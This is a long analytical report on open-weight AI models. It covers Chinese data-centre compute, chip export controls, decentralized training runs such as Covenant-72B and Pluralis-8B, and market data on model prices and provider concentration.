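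China's largest sites illustrate the difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used sales records to infer which chips were probably inside. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed closely, only two probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

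A training run that took three months at Colossus 2 in Tennessee would take about three and a half years at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, if the chips at both sites worked together equally well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

With about a tenth of the world's computing power, Chinese companies have kept their open-weight models within months of the best closed ones. Distillation may account for some of their success, and the figures don't show how long these companies can keep up if the American share of computing power continues to grow.

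### Chinese chips as a second source

An independent supply of chips would weaken America's hold over open models, most of which come from China. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 for Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, according to the newsletter China AI Dispatch. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek plans a cluster of Huawei chips that would use about a gigawatt of power. James (2026) writes in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai has finished a gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its computers, so a gigawatt site at full power would be far larger than any that Cottier and Bye describe in China. Either most of Z.ai's site was not yet running or their search missed it.

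A company that can run a finished model on Chinese chips may not be able to train the next one on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model of one trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is right, Horinger has more than twice as many chips as training such a model requires.

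The main limit is how many good chips China can make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Much of the gap comes from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with weights fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China can make for Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's total.

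American export policy could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. So the number of successors Chinese companies can train over the next few years depends partly on US export decisions.

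Users outside China who want to run Chinese models can't count on getting Chinese chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. A company in Brazil or Kenya can download the Chinese model K3 today, but will probably have to run it on American-designed hardware.

### How control of chips could reach released weights

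A government that can't recall a model could still try to keep people from running it. Some ways of doing this are already in use, and others have only been proposed.

| Control | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Limit which countries and companies can buy advanced chips | In force in the United States |
| Limits on where buyers can use chips | Keep chips sold to Chinese customers inside China | Reportedly in force |
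| Criminal ban on exports from Taiwan to all of China | Would let Taiwan prosecute people who divert servers | Under consideration in June 2026 |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Would require clouds to verify foreign customers and report some training runs | US government proposal, 2024 |
| Location checks on chips | Would show whether a chip had left the country its buyer named | Optional software from Nvidia; bill to require checks, 2025 |
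| Licences built into chips | Would stop a chip from working unless somebody renewed its permission | Research proposals |

Export licences matter most at present, and conflicting rules from two governments can block a sale that neither has banned outright. According to a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*, American regulators required Chinese customers to use their Nvidia chips only in China, while Beijing told the same companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad, so Chinese customs did not clear any H200s. The report relied on an unnamed source.

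Smugglers can also get around export licences. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was all spent on AI chips that cost $40,000 each, it would have bought 80,000 chips. At 32 chips per copy, these could run 2,500 copies of K3. That is plenty for people who want to use a released model, but 80,000 chips is only about as many as one large Chinese data centre holds. Taiwan may make smuggling harder. *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026) reports that its government was considering export rules that would cover all of China, not only blacklisted firms.

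Cloud companies could enforce limits more precisely, because they deal with their customers every day and can close an account immediately. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American clouds verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with hacking. Besides screening customers, cloud companies could refuse to host a particular model. But when a customer rents bare machines and loads its own weights, they would have to inspect what the customer is doing to enforce that refusal, and many businesses would not accept this.

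Controls built into chips would affect even people who own their hardware. A location check does little to a law-abiding owner, since it reveals only where the chip is. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional location-checking software, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to make such checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. A chip that needed its licence renewed regularly would do much more to weaken the case that an open release is permanent. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a hospital's machines from another country, even though the hospital had bought them outright and had the model's weights on its disks.

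Neither of these functions would reveal which model a chip was running. A chip could in principle check weights against a list of banned files, but a holder could evade this check by retraining the model slightly, which changes the numbers. To prevent that, the chip would have to run only approved models, as a games console runs only software its maker has signed. This would end most of the freedom open weights provide, and it would not affect the chips people already have.

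Controls on chips appeal to critics of open release because they could restore part of the power to withdraw a model. If K3 turned out to be dangerous, a government could order cloud companies to stop running it, which would make it very difficult for anyone to use thousands of copies. Such controls work best against harms that need a lot of computing, such as a large campaign of automated hacking. They do much less against someone who needs only one copy for a few days to help design a weapon, and almost nothing against a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

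## Whether scattered computers can train competitive models

People who each own a few accelerators might be able to train a model together over the internet, without a very large data centre. Several groups have done this. Their models work, but are years behind the best ones.

### Why training normally needs chips close together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated for the weights, and none can start the next step until this exchange is finished. Data centres therefore use special links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of these links at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a machine and tens between machines.

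Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years, with each exchange of data between computers taking about eight days.

One broken chip can also halt the whole training run. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta could replace a faulty chip with an identical one, but a volunteer may switch off their computer and not come back.

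### Exchanging less data

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training) to work around the slow connections. Each site starts with the same weights, trains alone for hundreds of steps on its own share of the text, and then calculates how its weights have changed. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site starts the next round from the updated weights.

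In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a language model across eight sites that exchanged updates once every 500 steps. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained on the same amount of data with an exchange at every step. But the largest model they tried had 400 million weights, and Kimi K3 has 7,000 times as many.

Later methods also compress what the sites send. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet, shows how much this saves. At 4 bytes per weight, one full update takes up

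72 billion × 4 bytes = 288 gigabytes.

Ordinary training would send 30 of these in 30 steps, or 8,640 gigabytes. Covenant AI's participants exchanged data once every 30 steps, and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so an update came to

72 billion × (64 ÷ 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

That is about 4,400 times less data. Participants saved most of what they had left out and added it to later updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each 20 minutes of training needed only 70 seconds of communication.

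They assumed a limit of 500 megabits per second on each participant's downloads. But with 20 participants, each had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of the 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds would be possible if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case the run needed much faster connections than most homes have.

Splitting training across sites also makes the computing less effective. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If each further eightfold increase in sites caused the same proportional loss, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a run in a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

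### The main runs over the public internet

The table covers models that groups trained from scratch over the internet. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Pluralis measured its own figure, and the other figures are based on the usual assumption of six operations per weight for each token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Machines | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
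| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 0.6 × 10²³ |
| Consilience, by Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Those of approved participants on its Psyche network | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, by Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, by Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 60 volunteers' machines at a time, plus 44 of its own | 0.3 × 10²³ |

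Lidin and colleagues compared three of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Consilience, which was still being trained, scored 24.2%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly better than the 65.6% scored by Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

Covenant-72B is good evidence that the method works, since it matched Llama 2, a model of similar size trained in a data centre. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, 32 months before the Covenant-72B paper, and it was not the best model even then. The participants also weren't ordinary computer owners, since eight B200s would cost about $320,000 at the price assumed earlier.

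Pluralis let people take part with a gaming graphics card by dividing the model into seven parts, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Text passed through the parts in turn, and the machines compressed the signals they sent each other about 100-fold. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer machines contributed. The Pluralis-8B run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as training a comparable model in a data centre would, but it was the smallest of the four runs.

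### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI estimates that a site using a gigawatt of power could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 6,000 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Meta's Prometheus cluster is about one gigawatt. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models.

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent runs suggest slower progress. Covenant AI published its model 15 months after Prime Intellect's report on INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computing, or about fivefold growth a year. At that pace the gap would not close,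 though two runs are too few to establish a reliable trend.

Slow connections may not be the main obstacle to decentralized training. Epoch AI calculates that better compression alone would have let Prime Intellect train a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. Larger models also need more training text, so the run would have used 64 times as much computation. This supports the claim in Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* that decentralized training faces no fundamental technical barrier.

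The harder problem is getting enough machines. Epoch AI draws comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, the largest project of its kind, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, over 40 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, which is roughly what a gigawatt AI site costs. But Bitcoin pays its participants in a currency they can sell, and a group training a free model would need some other way to pay its participants.

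Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, although it could produce much larger open models than it has so far.

### The same methods in large companies' hands

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from large companies that spread one run across their own data centres. The companies have reason to do this because a single site may not have enough power. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a ten-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first.

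Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed it achieved in one. Google has trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using a newer version of DiLoCo in which the sites don't wait for one another. In simulations with eight data centres, this needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). In a separate test with real models, average accuracy fell slightly, from 64.4% to 64.1%.

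The newer method may most help owners of the largest clusters, because they lose the largest share of computing time to chip failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations of clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 150,000 chips, splitting the cluster into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 88% to 99%. With 2.4 million chips, it rose from 40% to 86%.

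DiLoCo therefore lets small owners train models they couldn't have trained before, but doesn't obviously bring them closer to Google.

### Who pays for a run, and who can stop it

Covenant-72B took about 81 days to train, based on Lidin and colleagues' figures for batch size and timing. On average, 24 participants were active at any time, but the system used the work of only 17. With eight chips each, the 24 active participants used about 380,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network, so the supply of machines depended partly on what those rewards were worth.

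Pluralis relied on volunteers but supplied much of the computing power itself. It alone ran the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for 30% of the pooled computing power, and it contributed four machines to each of the other parts.

A donor can pay for a larger run in a data centre. In August 2026 Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives its planned training compute as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times Covenant-72B's, on 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. Marin publishes its data, code and failed experiments as it goes, so others could learn to repeat the work. But according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Lori Huang and Nvidia's Jensen Huang donated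 the computing power. An open project that depends on such gifts still relies on the owners of chips, even if this donor attached no conditions.

Control can stay concentrated even when the computers are scattered. Anyone with suitable hardware could offer to join Covenant-72B's training, but a validator chose which contributions to use, and participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Pluralis decided who could join its run and could remove participants by refusing to renew their credentials. A court order to Cloudflare could have seriously disrupted the first run, and an order to Pluralis could have done the same to the second, though the organisers might have found another storage company or moved abroad.

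A model trained by many people may not be open. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party held all of Pluralis-8B's weights, though Pluralis had machines working on every part of the model and stored its checkpoints, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent this, letting participants train and run a model together while no one can extract the weights. This could help pay for training, because users would have to go through the network that owned the model. It would also remove the protection that defenders of open release want, since nobody would have a copy to use if the network shut down or raised its prices.

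### Continuing to train released weights

Scattered owners can do much more with a model that somebody else has already released. Covenant AI used 14.8 billion tokens to teach its finished model to follow instructions, just over 1% of what it had used to train the model from scratch. Training K3 on 15 billion tokens would take about

6 × 104 billion active weights × 15 billion tokens ≈ 9 × 10²¹ FLOP,

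which is less than a third of the computing in the Pluralis-8B run. Memory would be a bigger problem. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at each site, and training takes more memory than running the model does. Small owners would have to divide K3 among themselves, as Pluralis did with its much smaller model.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered machines. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which separate machines can make without waiting for one another, even with weights that are a few updates old. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines took part, and those making attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights.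 Prime Intellect's larger INTELLECT-3 also began with an existing model, but the company trained it centrally, so its results aren't evidence of what scattered machines can do.

If companies stopped releasing open models, owners of scattered computers would do better to keep training the last one released than to start again. Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model from 32 months earlier. Mozilla estimates that open models currently trail closed ones by about four months, so the last open model would take more than two years to fall 32 months behind, even if nobody improved it. Further training could keep it from falling behind as quickly, especially at work that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

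Critics of open release have reason to worry about the same ability, because scattered owners could train a released model to be better at hacking. Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres would miss training elsewhere. A government could still act against the organisers of a public run like INTELLECT-2, but would have more trouble with a private group that needed only a few rented machines.

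## What market data show about prices and concentration

Most people who use open-weight models buy answers from a company that hosts the weights, rather than training or running the models themselves. Closed developers compete for the same customers. Sales, prices and downloads offer some evidence on whether open releases have limited anyone's market power so far.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its rivals' prices

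On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released the weights, a paper on how it trained the model, and several smaller models distilled from R1. It also sold access to R1 on its own servers for $0.55 per million input tokens. OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, its leading reasoning model, so R1 was 96% cheaper (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*).

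Some rivals changed their plans soon after R1's release. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some launches forward. On January 31 it launched o3-mini at $1.10, compared with $3 for its earlier small reasoning model. OpenAI had promised in December to launch o3-mini around the end of January, so R1 can't explain the launch, though it may have affected the price. The same day, Altman said OpenAI needed a different strategy on open source, and the company published gpt-oss six months later. In February the Chinese company Baidu, which had long defended closed models, announced that it would publish its next ones.

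Du compares prices by quarter and finds that reasoning models cost 19 times as much as other models at the end of 2024, half as much in early 2025, and 23 times as much in the following quarter. Du concludes that the high prices had reflected market power rather than cost. But the early 2025 figure is the price of R1 itself, and the next quarter's reasoning price of $10 matches the launch price of OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI cut to $2 that June. These figures don't show that R1 forced rivals to lower their prices, or that rivals later regained the power to raise them.

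Prices were also falling before R1. Du found that the trend in 60 price records changed most sharply in May 2024. That month OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek launched V2 at $0.14. V2, like R1, was an open-weight model, so open release may have contributed to the change, but the records don't show how much of it came from V2 and how much from OpenAI's own progress. Competition between closed developers mattered as well. In February 2025 Google was charging $0.10 for the closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

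Even if rivals clearly cut prices in response to R1, it would be hard to tell whether the open weights caused the cuts, because DeepSeek published the weights and undercut its rivals at the same time. A closed R1 at $0.55 might have put just as much pressure on OpenAI. Publishing the weights made the cheap alternative harder to withdraw, since other hosts could keep selling it if DeepSeek raised its price or closed.

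Investors first took R1 as bad news for chipmakers, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27. But the economics of complements suggests that free models should increase demand for chips. By October Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, though much else had changed in AI by then. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. This could mean that investors expect open models to lead more kinds of firms to invest, or that they expect faster growth or greater danger.

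DeepSeek's dominance after R1 was brief. Tunguz (2025) found that DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% by the end of the year. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated its share of enterprise use at only 1% in mid-2025.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

Supporters of open weights often say that three providers control 88% of the American enterprise market. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeats the figure in an article by an employee of Reflection, a company that signed the open-weights letter. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

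*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. Menlo conducted it with a research firm's help from November 7 to 25, 2025. Respondents estimated how much of their companies' AI work used each model. Menlo gave more weight to companies with larger applications and checked the results against published accounts where it could. Menlo describes the resulting figures as both shares of usage and estimated shares of spending.

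| Provider | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

The leader changed, but the three companies' combined share rose. Open models' share fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, even though R1 was released in January 2025, and Chinese open models had only 1%. Any restraint that open releases put on the leading companies that year therefore didn't come from taking their enterprise customers.

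Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Menlo's top three alone give

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

American merger guidelines issued in December 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. For the wider market, Du finds a lower HHI that fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Du calls the 2026 level moderate concentration, but only by using an older threshold of 2,500. More than three-quarters of the fall had happened by the third quarter of 2024, before R1 was released.

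A survey by another investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), ranked the companies differently, with OpenAI taking about 56% of enterprise spending. According to The Decoder, a16z questioned 100 executives at very large companies and is an investor in OpenAI. In each survey, therefore, the top company was one the sponsor had invested in. The two surveys' results are much closer for the three companies' combined share, which a16z's respondents expected to be 89% of spending in 2026.

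Menlo's figure is a year old and covers only the United States. It may also miss some use of open models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't buy access through an API. Menlo's spending totals leave out payments to hosting companies such as Fireworks, which are one of the main sources of paid access to open models.

### Many tokens, little money

More recent figures come from gateways, services that pass requests from applications to many different models. On the gateway run by the cloud company Vercel, open-weight models handled 11% of tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, but accounted for less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel reported a month later that they handled 36% of tokens in July and accounted for nearly 9% of spending. In August they handled 56% of tokens,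 according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

This growth can lower the average price even if no seller cuts prices. Suppose a token from a closed model costs $1. July's figures then imply that an open-model token cost about 18 cents and the average token about 70 cents. If neither price changed in August, the shift towards open models would have lowered the average to about 54 cents, a drop of 23%, close to the 23.2% Kitson reports. Customers who switched saved money, but those who stayed with closed models may have paid as much as before.

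OpenRouter's figures show a similar change. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models accounted for about 21% of its tokens and 4% of the revenue from May to September 2025. By June 2026, they handled 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. Not every Chinese model is open-weight, however.

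Closed developers still earn much more per token. Anthropic had about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending on OpenRouter, according to an analysis of the platform's data in Fortune (2026), so customers paid about seven times as much per token for its models as for all others. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that spending on the platform grew only 7.6-fold from early January to mid-November, while paid token use grew 44-fold. The average price per token therefore fell 83%, but as on Vercel's gateway, part of that fall may only reflect a move to cheaper models.

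OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles about 1% of the market or less, and its customers chose it because it makes switching easy. Its figures exclude, for example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a hospital that runs a model on its own servers. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

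### Why buyers keep paying for closed models

Nagle and Yue found many closed models, including popular ones, that had an open rival with both a higher test score and a lower price. For example, a Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. After allowing for price and test scores, they found that customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

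If every customer had switched to the better and cheaper model, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. Nagle and Yue extend this to the whole market and estimate a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. They assume a market of $35.1 billion, projected from Menlo's estimate for the first half of the year. Menlo's December report put enterprise spending on model APIs for the whole year at only $12.5 billion, which would reduce the saving to about $9 billion.

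The tests may also make the waste look larger than it is. Open models trail closed ones by more on tests with secret questions, so a customer who found GPT-4.1 better for its own work may have been right. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Frank Nagle, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, gives other reasons companies choose closed models. Companies build software around one model and find it costly to switch, and they worry about reliability, security and regulation. Some also wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

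Other evidence suggests that customers rarely switch providers. Only 11% of teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had done so within a year, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 27% named the cost of computing as a problem with open models, 23% named the difficulty of deployment, and 17% named poor performance. A free model can therefore be expensive to adopt, which weakens a customer's threat to leave.

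Near the frontier, Mozilla also found that the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index at 60% of the price, and two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Mozilla has campaigned for open software since its founding and signed the open-weights letter, so it has an interest in a comparison that favours open models, but the scores and list prices come from others. List prices per token can mislead, because one model may need twice as many tokens as another for the same job. Anthropic has also released a stronger model since September.

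The discount is larger in most of the market. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. If open models were forcing closed developers to match their prices, a gap that large should not last. The gap suggests that many closed-model customers don't regard open models as close substitutes, even if their test scores are similar.

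### Who downloads which models

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Hugging Face, examined concentration among open models using the company's records of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model. For most comparisons, they included only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

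Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell as thousands of people adapted the image model Stable Diffusion. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together reached 14% of downloads of recent models, and China's share (17.1%) passed America's (15.8%).

Still, no developer is close to a monopoly on open-model downloads. The published shares of the ten most downloaded developers imply an HHI of roughly 500, compared with at least 2,770 for enterprise spending. The download figure is rough because the most downloaded publisher, with 16.4%, mainly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would raise the HHI if most went to one or two leaders, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and lower it if they were spread among many.

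Download figures count a student who downloads a model and never opens it the same as a host that serves it to a million people. They also leave out closed models, so they can show whether one open developer is replacing another, but not whether open models have reduced OpenAI's market power.

### Many hosts for the same weights

Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering the open model DeepSeek-V3 in 2025. Five services, including Amazon's and Google's clouds, sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

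*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six open models. The table gives the results for a short mathematics test.

| Model | Hosts | Highest price compared with lowest | Correct answers, by host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 8.8 times | 56–85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.1 times | 40–75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 2.3 times | 100% |
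| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 2.0 times | 80–85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 1.9 times | 53–72% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4 | 1.5 times | 100% |

The same weights can give different answers because hosts may compress them differently or run them with different software. Expensive hosts were usually faster, but no more accurate or reliable. In five of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host performed clearly worse than the best one. Using the cheapest host that was good enough typically cost half as much as using the most expensive.

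Hosts therefore compete, but imperfectly. Customers can switch hosts and keep the same model, but they need to test the new host's version first. They also need to keep testing after they switch, because the cheapest adequate host sometimes changed within weeks, usually when a host became overloaded or stopped offering the model.

In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. If customers moved to cheaper hosts of the same weights, that would show that open release limited DeepSeek's power over them.

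Many hosts can depend on the same chip supplier. Lambert considers Baseten, Fireworks and Together the best indicators of the market, and notes that Amazon and Microsoft probably have a large share too. The first three rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has invested in all of them. Amazon and the specialist hosts Cerebras and Groq design some of their own chips, but Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025.

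Suppose a hypothetical market has 16 hosts with equal shares, of which 14 use Nvidia's chips and two each make their own. The HHI is 625 if we count hosts, which looks very competitive, but about 7,700 if we count chip suppliers. A rise in Nvidia's prices would affect 14 hosts at once. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for the real market, or to find out how many hosts rent machines from the same few clouds.

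### What a better test would measure

An alternative can hold prices down even if few customers use it, so open models' small share of spending doesn't prove that they have failed to restrain prices. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably limit closed models' prices, but acknowledge they can't rule out other explanations.

Price trends fit a limited version of this claim. Du finds that prices of cheap and mid-range models halve every 13 to 19 months, while those of the most expensive models follow no steady downward trend. We would expect this if open models restrained the price of abilities they already have but not of the newest ones. Falling costs could produce much the same pattern, because developers learn to provide older abilities more cheaply whether or not anyone publishes weights.

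A better test would track the prices of individual closed models before and after an open rival appeared, and compare them with the prices of closed models that had no such rival. If prices fell 50% in the first group and 30% in the second within six months, the 20-point difference would be a first estimate of the open rivals' effect. Researchers could use independent hosts' prices to adjust for changes in the cost of computing. They would also need to compare open releases with launches of cheap closed models, such as Gemini Flash, to separate the effect of openness from the effect of low prices.

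A powerful supplier can set terms other than price. Researchers could record how many customers move when a provider changes its rules or withdraws a model, how long they take, and what it costs them. They would also need to know how many customers could find machines to run models on if they all moved at once.

These market data would not measure political or military power. Claude Fable 5 had a published price on the day the US government forced Anthropic to shut it off, and a customer could not have predicted the shutdown from that price. A government could also let its citizens buy cheap tokens from dozens of hosts while it kept the best models and most of the chips for its own army and police. To detect that kind of concentration, researchers would have to find out who can use the strongest unreleased models, how much computing power each government and company controls, and who could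 stop them.
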